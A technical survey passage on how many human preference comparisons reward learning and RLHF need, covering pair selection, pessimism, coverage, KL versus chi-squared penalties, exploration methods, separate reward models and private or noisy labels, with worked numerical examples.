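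The margin column is also hard to interpret. The theorem uses the margin of the true reward, but the table reports the margin of the learned reward, which depends partly on training. With 4,096 features and 10,000 pairs, some choice of weights may reproduce every label, and the learned margin would then depend on when training stops. A better test would use many training sets, exclude any drawn from the same source as the test set, and check whether connectivity predicts accuracy better than simple measures of topic overlap.

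### Choosing which pairs to label

If labels cost money, it makes sense to collect the ones that reduce the error most. Zhu and colleagues use their bound to suggest asking next about the pair with the largest zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z, which is the pair whose features the earlier comparisons cover least. In optimal design, the developer instead decides in advance how often to ask about each pair. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the best frequencies reduce the largest value of zᵀΣ⁻¹z to d, the number of features.

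Suppose each pair of responses differs in one of two features, and only 1% of the available pairs differ in the second. If the responses in each pair have nearly equal scores, estimating a feature's weight to a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 labels on pairs that differ in that feature. Estimating both weights this precisely therefore takes about 40,000 labels if pairs are chosen at random, but only 800 if both kinds of pair are chosen equally often.

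That fiftyfold reduction applies to the worst-measured feature. If only 1% of the cases that matter in use depend on the second feature, equal selection gives the same average squared error as random selection. The best design for reducing average error spends about 9% of the labels on the second feature and needs 40% fewer labels to reach the same error. A developer worried about rare medical errors may want equal selection, but one trying to improve typical answers may gain little from it.

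Choosing pairs that look like ties is not always efficient either. A label on a near-tie gives the most information about the score gap, but if the responses are almost identical, it gives little information about the weights. For a reward with one feature, the most informative pair has a gap of about 2.4, where annotators choose the higher-scoring response 92% of the time. One label on such a pair gives as much information as 7.5 labels on pairs with a gap of 0.5. Finding these pairs requires a rough estimate of the reward, so the developer has to alternate between labelling pairs and fitting the reward.

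A developer who only needs to find the best response can stop comparing clearly weaker ones early. Suppose a favourite beats one rival 55% of the time and eight others 90% of the time. The close comparison needs 740 labels, and collecting that many for every rival would take about 6,600. By the same inequality, twelve labels are enough for each weak rival, so the total falls to about 830. A real procedure needs more, because the win rates aren't known in advance and it must allow for errors in all nine comparisons.

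Zhu and colleagues did not test their selection rule. Pukdee and colleagues tested a form of optimal design on their synthetic items by choosing the distribution of rejected responses to maximise connectivity. This raised connectivity at every scale of the true reward but improved accuracy only when the reward differences were large. When they were small, the margins limited accuracy and better-connected pairs didn't help. The calculation also used the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The experiment shows that the choice of pairs can affect accuracy, but gives little idea of how much a real labelling project would save by choosing them this way.

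If no single score fits the annotators' preferences, concentrating labels on a few kinds of pair can also change the fitted ranking, as in the example that failed the triangle test.

### Does any misspecification multiply the cost?

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), makes a much stronger claim about misspecification. Guo argues that ranking m items takes on the order of m log m/Δ² comparisons if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true, where Δ is the smallest score gap, but about m²/γ² if any win probability departs from the model, where γ is the largest departure.

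This can't be right for ranking the items by their best-fitting scores, because the second formula grows without limit as the departure shrinks. For 100 items with Δ = 0.05 and γ = 10⁻⁷, ignoring constants, the first formula gives 184,000 labels and the second gives 10¹⁸. But each label has at most a one in ten million chance of differing from the label that an exact Bradley-Terry annotator would have given. All 184,000 labels therefore match that annotator's with probability above 98%, so any method that works under the exact model still works almost as often.

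The formula does suit a different task, estimating every pair's win probability to within γ. There are about m²/2 pairs, and each needs on the order of log m/γ² labels for all the estimates to be accurate at once. Guo's upper bound comes from this procedure. Someone might use these estimates to detect a departure of size γ, and smaller departures are harder to detect.

Guo's simulation doesn't support the formula for ranking either. With 100 items, the number of labels needed rose from 1,847 under the exact model to 15,329 at γ = 0.01. The larger figure is about three labels per pair, far too few to estimate any win probability to within one percentage point. The simulation is evidence that misspecification can increase the number of labels needed for ranking, but a developer should not use m²/γ² to decide how many labels to collect for reward training.

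## How many comparisons a good policy needs

A reward estimate can be accurate for nearly every response and still produce a bad policy. Training raises the probability of the responses with the highest estimated scores, and some of those estimates are high only because they are wrong. Suppose one response is worth 1 point and its estimate is exact. A hundred others are worth 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each has a 2.3% chance of outscoring the good response, but the chance that at least one does is 90%. When that happens, a policy that gives the top-scoring response loses a full point.

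Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which this problem persists however many comparisons the developer collects. The reward is a weighted sum of two features. Response A has both features, B has only the first, C has neither, and D has only the second. The true weights are −1 and 0.1, so A, B, C and D have rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the n comparisons are between A and B, and the other is between B and C.

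The many comparisons of A with B measure the second weight accurately, but only the last comparison measures the first. B wins that comparison with probability σ(−1) = 27%. If B wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the assumed bound on the weights allows, about 1.36. The greedy policy, which gives the response with the highest estimated reward, then answers A, whose true reward is one point lower than D's. More comparisons of A with B don't make this less likely. With 10,000 comparisons, the one badly estimated pair contributes only 0.024 points to the root-mean-square error over all compared pairs.

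### Pessimism

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to judge each policy by the worst reward that the data still allow. It has four steps:

1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep all the weights within a distance f of the fit, where f comes from the estimation bound in the previous section. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true weights.
3. Choose a baseline, and give each policy the smallest advantage over the baseline that any weights in the set imply. This is the estimated advantage minus f·√(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z), where z is the difference between the policy's average features and the baseline's.
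4. Choose the policy with the largest of these values.

In the example, let n be 10,000, f be 0.05 and the baseline be C. Only one comparison in 10,000 involved the first feature, so the square root is about 100 for A and B, and about 1 for D.

| Response | True advantage over C | Estimated advantage | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5.00 | −3.54 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.36 | 5.00 | −3.64 |
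| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The pessimistic policy answers D. With less data, D's penalty might exceed 0.10, and the policy would answer C and lose only 0.1.

Pessimism limits the loss to the amount by which it undervalues the best policy, provided the set contains the true weights. The chosen policy is then at least as good as its pessimistic value, which is at least as high as the best policy's pessimistic value because the algorithm chose the highest. Errors about responses the best policy would not give therefore do not affect this limit. For d features, the number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε is proportional to d/ε² times the square of a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's features. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

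The choice of baseline matters more than one would expect from the theorem. Comparisons don't determine the level of the reward, so a pessimistic policy has to use pessimistic estimates of each answer's advantage over some baseline. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data, which in their own example is B's. Relative to B, A has a pessimistic value of 0.05, while C and D have large negative values because only one comparison connects them to B. The pessimistic policy therefore answers A whichever way that comparison came out, and always loses a full point, whereas the greedy policy does so only 27% of the time. The theorem still holds, but its bound becomes useless with this baseline. Pessimism therefore protects a developer only against doing worse than the chosen baseline.

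### Coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the data cover a policy π by averaging π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π, where π_ref is the reference policy that generated the responses annotators compared. This average is 1 for π_ref itself and 1,000 for a policy that always gives a response π_ref produces once in 1,000 samples.

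In the second case, about 2 in 1,000 random pairs contain the good response. Estimating a near-tie with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 labels on pairs that contain it, so a developer would need about 200,000 random pairs. A developer who could choose the pairs would need only 400.

The coefficient can be very large for long responses. If the ratios for individual tokens are independent and each averages 1.1, the ratio for a 200-token response averages 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The coefficient is best read as a worst case, because it doesn't account for what a reward model learns from features that responses share.

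A method has a single-policy guarantee if the number of comparisons it needs to match a given policy grows with that policy's coefficient. Such a method can match the best policy that the data cover well, and it can't do much worse than the reference policy, whose coefficient is 1. A method has only an all-policy guarantee if the number grows with the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce. This condition requires much more of the data, which must cover bad responses well enough to show that they are bad. In the example with A, B, C and D, the greedy policy fails because the data contain nothing to correct the estimates for A and B.

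### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as an approximate form of pessimism, but Huang and colleagues disagree. They report that both DPO and training on a separate reward model have only all-policy guarantees, because the KL penalty grows too slowly as responses become rarer.

Suppose we collect 10,000 random pairs. A response with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in about 20 of them, and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 appears in about 0.2 on average. The typical error in a response's estimated reward is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of appearances, so it is ten times as large for the rarer response. But the KL penalty for always giving a response is β times the natural log of one over its reference probability, so it is only 11.5β for the rarer response, compared with 6.9β for the other.

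Huang and colleagues instead use the χ² divergence, which is the coverage coefficient minus 1 (some papers halve it). The penalty for always giving the response is then 999β in the first case and 99,999β in the second. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the rarer response is worth no more than the others, but a lucky comparison raises its score by 2 points. A policy trained with the KL penalty gives this response 99.98% of the time, while one trained with the χ² penalty gives it 0.011% of the time, 11 times as often as the reference policy does.

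A short calculation shows why the χ² penalty gives a single-policy guarantee. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward over responses from the reference policy, after removing the constant for each prompt, and let C be a policy's coverage coefficient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the policy's estimated average reward is at most e√C. For any c > 0, this is at most cC/2 + e²/(2c). Subtracting both terms from the estimated average reward gives a lower bound on the true average, as pessimism requires. The second term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is chosen. If C\* is the coefficient of the policy we want to match and c = e/√C\*, the total loss is at most 2e√C\*. Since e² falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, a loss of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to C\*/ε².

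χPO, the resulting algorithm, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses β log z as the score, with z = π/π_ref, χPO uses β(log z + z). The extra z means that a large rise in a response's probability requires a proportionally large score. The change adds almost no computation, but χPO keeps DPO's assumptions about annotators, the reference policy and the policy class.

A simpler idea is to add an imitation term to DPO that rewards the policy for keeping the reference policy's responses probable. Huang and colleagues show that this doesn't give a single-policy guarantee unless the set of candidate policies is convex, a condition that language models don't meet.

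### A faster rate under a KL penalty

All the bounds so far grow as 1/ε², so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. If the aim is to maximise the penalised objective instead of the reward, the number needed can grow as 1/ε.

The formula for the penalised objective in the first section shows that a policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_r), where π_r is the best policy for the true reward. A small reward error causes a proportional change in the policy's probabilities, and the KL divergence near its minimum grows with the square of that change. This shortfall is therefore roughly the variance of the reward error under the policy, divided by 2β.

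Take two equally good responses and a uniform reference policy. If the estimated gap is 0.1 instead of 0, the loss is 0.00125 at β = 1 and 0.011 at β = 0.1. When the error also reverses the order of the two responses, the loss can be larger. If the true gap is g in favour of one response and the estimated gap is g in favour of the other, the loss is g·tanh(g/(2β)):

| Error in the gap (2g) | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.01 |
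|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.046 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| 0.05 | 0.00031 | 0.0031 | 0.021 |

At β = 1, halving the error divides the loss by four. At β = 0.01, halving the error only about halves the loss, because the penalty is too weak to limit the loss from a wrong choice. For two nearly tied responses, reaching an average penalised loss of 0.001 takes about 500 labels at β = 1 and about 50,000 at β = 0.01. Without a penalty, keeping the average loss below 0.001 for every possible reward gap between the responses takes about 116,000 labels.

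*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves this for general reward models. Let N be the number of reward functions needed to approximate, to within ε, every reward the model can represent. For a linear model, log N is roughly proportional to the number of features. When β is below 1/4 and ε is below 1/256, there are problems on which any algorithm needs at least the smaller of log N/(βε) and log N/ε² comparisons, up to a constant factor.

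They also give an algorithm that nearly reaches this bound by collecting labels in two stages. It first fits a reward to pairs from the reference policy and trains an intermediate policy on it. It then collects new pairs from the intermediate policy and refits the reward to all the data. Ignoring constants, the two stages need

e^B · D² · log N/β² and e^B · log N/(βε)

comparisons. B is the upper limit on rewards, and e^B is the exponential factor from the logistic link. D² measures coverage through rewards instead of probabilities. It is the largest possible ratio of the squared error at one response to the average squared error under the reference policy. For a linear model with d features, a well-designed reference policy makes D² about d.

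The first stage only has to bring every reward error below about β. The intermediate policy then gives every response a probability within a constant factor of the final policy's, so the second stage samples the responses the final policy is likely to give. Poor coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the two stages need 10,000 comparisons each, times the common factors. If coverage multiplied the second number, the total would be about a million. The theory therefore supports spending half the labelling budget on responses from a partly trained model.

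Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that later work used pessimism to achieve the 1/ε rate from a fixed dataset with only single-policy coverage.

### What the fast rate leaves out

The fast rate helps only when the target error ε is smaller than β. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) studies a related problem in which rewards are known but the results of actions are random. The number of samples needed there is proportional to 1/(ε·max(ε, β)), so the slow rate applies until ε falls below β. Liu's exact figures don't carry over to text, because appending a token has only one possible result.

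In practice β is often small. Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the best values reported for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. At β = 0.02, the fast rate applies only to losses well below 0.02 points, which are too small for most developers to care about.

The fast rate also measures progress towards the penalised optimum, which may give up a lot of reward. If the best response has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000 and β is 0.1, always giving it incurs a KL penalty of 0.69 points, so the optimal policy may instead give a response that is up to 0.69 points worse. Reducing that loss to 0.01 requires a β of about 0.0014. Aiming for an error of 0.01 then puts the problem back in the slow regime. Liu makes this point about regularisation used only to approximate the unpenalised optimum.

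A large β causes the opposite problem. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy is within 1/(8β) of the penalised optimum. At β = 10, a developer can get within 0.0125 of the optimum without collecting any labels, but only because the objective hardly allows the model to change.

### Exploring during training

No analysis of a fixed dataset can reveal the value of a response the dataset doesn't contain. A developer who collects labels during training can look for such responses, but repeatedly sampling from the current policy may not find them. A response that the policy produces with probability one in a million will probably not appear in 100,000 pairs.

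The standard solution is optimism. Among rewards that fit the data reasonably well, the algorithm picks the one under which the best policy would have the greatest advantage over a baseline. Either the new policy achieves the predicted advantage, or the new comparisons should expose the error. XPO, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this by adding one term to DPO. With the reference policy as the baseline, the predicted advantage of π_r, the best policy under reward r, equals −β times the average of log(π_r/π_ref) over responses from the reference policy. Optimism therefore makes the reference policy's responses less probable. Huang and colleagues observe that the added term is the earlier imitation term with its sign reversed.

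Li and Yan show that optimism can make an algorithm keep comparing the wrong responses. Suppose A is worth 1, B and C are worth 0, and the reference policy is uniform. VPO, a method by Cen and colleagues, draws both responses from the current policy and measures the advantage over a fixed baseline, which in this example gives A more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't contain A. The data then don't rule out a reward that ranks A last, and such a reward gives the greatest advantage over the baseline. The next policy almost never gives A, so the algorithm again compares only B and C and learns nothing about A. If the range of possible rewards is 10 times β, the policy stays at least half a point below the optimum for about 11,000 rounds, with probability at least 16%.

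XPO and a similar method called SELM avoid this case by comparing the current policy's response with one from the reference policy. This fails when the reference policy is poor. Suppose it gives a terrible response 99.98% of the time, and the two other possible responses are worth 10 and 8 points more. Both good responses beat the terrible one almost every time, so the labels don't show which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the loss stays above 0.01 for up to 10,000 rounds. The 0.01 bound is very loose. At β = 0.1, a policy that splits its answers evenly between the two good responses loses about 0.93.

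Their redesign draws one response from the latest policy and the other from the previous one, and uses the latest policy as the baseline for optimism. As the policies improve, annotators compare good responses with slightly better ones, where each label is informative. This avoids the huge number of labels needed to measure a wide gap directly. In 2025, Chen and colleagues also proposed an exploration method whose sample complexity grows polynomially with the reward range instead of exponentially.

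Li and Yan bound the regret, the total loss over T rounds, by order T^((β+1)/(β+2)). Reaching an average loss of ε therefore takes about 1/ε^(2+β) rounds, or 1/ε³ at β = 1. The earlier methods need about 1/ε² rounds, multiplied by factors exponential in the reward range divided by β. Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding those factors requires a slower rate.

Their result is far from practical use. It covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no shared features. With no penalty and 1,000 responses, the bound is on the order of 10¹²/ε² rounds. The two failure cases are more useful because they show that developers should avoid pairs that leave out the responses in doubt and pairs with an obvious winner.

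### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu and colleagues prove that an algorithm needs neither optimism nor pessimism if it maximises the penalised objective. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the best policy for the current estimate and one from the reference policy, then refits the estimate to all the labels. Its regret over T rounds grows only as log T, so reaching an average loss of ε takes about 1/ε rounds. In their simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as more complicated methods. The proof also covers Nash learning with a KL penalty.

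The KL penalty itself makes the policy explore. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward gives each response a probability between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability, so it never completely rules out a response that the reference policy can produce.

But the regret bound contains the same factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. Even if every other factor were 1, reducing the average loss to 0.01 at β = 0.1 would take about 38 million rounds. The bound therefore supports the words "provably efficient" in the paper's title only when the penalty is strong. Greedy sampling is also vulnerable to the terrible reference policy, because it makes the same uninformative comparisons as XPO.

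The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors, the complexity of the reward or policy class, and the exponential factor that the logistic link adds to most of these bounds. The rates for two-stage and greedy sampling apply to the penalised objective.

| Method | What it assumes | Comparisons for a loss of ε | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or a reward model, without pessimism | Data cover every candidate policy | (Largest coefficient)/ε² | Ordinary training |
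| Pessimistic maximum likelihood | Linear reward; data cover the best policy relative to the baseline | (Coverage of the best policy's features)²/ε² | Worst case over a set of rewards; impractical for networks |
| χPO | Data cover the policy to be matched | C\*/ε² | Same as DPO |
| Two-stage sampling | New labels from an intermediate policy | D²/β² + 1/(βε) | Two rounds of fitting |
| Optimistic exploration (XPO, VPO, SELM) | New labels every round | 1/ε², times factors exponential in reward range/β | DPO or reward training with an extra term, every round |
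| Comparing successive policies | One prompt, separate responses, reference policy not too far from human preferences | 1/ε^(2+β) | Search over rewards every round |
| Greedy sampling | New labels every round | e^(1/β)/ε | Refitting every round |

### Does a separate reward model save labels?

There is a simple argument that two-stage training can't get more out of the comparisons than DPO. The reward model is computed from the comparisons, so it contains no information that they lack. Sampling new responses and scoring them with the reward model adds no human judgments either. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) starts from this argument and shows that DPO and two-stage training have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly corresponding sets of functions.

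Real reward models and policies don't correspond so neatly, and Swamy and colleagues argue that training a separate reward model takes fewer labels when judging an answer is simpler than writing one. If ten numbers are enough to describe what makes an answer good, but the policy that produces such answers takes a thousand, then estimating the reward needs about a hundredth as many labels as estimating the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy using computation instead of more labels. DPO could match this if it searched only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, but nobody has a practical way to restrict it to them.

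Their experiments on summarising text support this explanation. Training on newly sampled responses, labelled by a reward model learned from the same data, did better than training on the original comparisons alone, even when both used DPO's loss. The advantage disappeared when the summaries were only two words long, which makes writing about as easy as judging. It could also have disappeared because a reference policy covers two-word summaries far better than long ones. A second, more convincing test kept the usual length but scored summaries by their overlap with a human-written one that the model couldn't see, so judging was as hard as writing. The new samples again brought no advantage. Both tests used small models on one task, so the size of the saving elsewhere is unknown.

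A reward model has another advantage that doesn't depend on simplicity. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers can keep its scores within fixed limits, while DPO's implicit scores are unbounded. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 49.95% each and C 0.1%, and the data contain only comparisons of A with B, in which each wins half the time. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A to B, so a policy that gives C 90% and A and B 5% each fits perfectly. With a reward model whose scores lie between 0 and 1, the trained policy can raise C to at most 0.27% at β = 1. This protection weakens as β falls. At β = 0.1, a score of 1 for C and 0 for the others would raise C to 96%.

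A separate reward model can save labels when good answers are easier to recognise than to write, or when the data have gaps and the penalty is strong. If neither condition holds, it only adds another model that can introduce errors. DPO has a separate problem when the policy can't represent the best answer, and more labels don't solve it.

### Private and noisy labels

Annotators may not want anyone to know which answer they preferred, for example on a political question. Their software can protect them by flipping each label at random with a known probability q before sending it. If q = 1/(1 + e), or 26.9%, then seeing the submitted label changes the odds on the true label by a factor of at most e. This guarantee meets the usual definition of local differential privacy with a privacy parameter of 1.

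Flipping labels with probability q moves every win probability towards one half, from p to q + (1 − 2q)p. For near-ties, this multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2q)², which is 4.7 at a privacy parameter of 1 and about 400 at 0.1. The error still falls as 1/√n, so privacy doesn't by itself remove the fast rate under a KL penalty. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) studies the penalised objective with private labels, both for fixed datasets and for labels collected during training.

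Careless annotators have the same effect as deliberate flipping, and the effect is worst for large gaps. If 5% of labels are flipped, measuring a near-tie takes 1.2 times as many labels, but measuring a gap of 5 points to a standard error of 0.1 takes about ten times as many, 148,000 instead of 15,000. This is because random flips outnumber the rare, informative labels that favour the worse response.

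The developer knows q for private labels and can correct for it, but doesn't know q for careless annotators. Ignoring it biases the fit, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. For example, a response with a true lead of 5 points wins 94.4% of comparisons instead of 99.3%, so the Bradley-Terry fit estimates its lead as 2.8 points.
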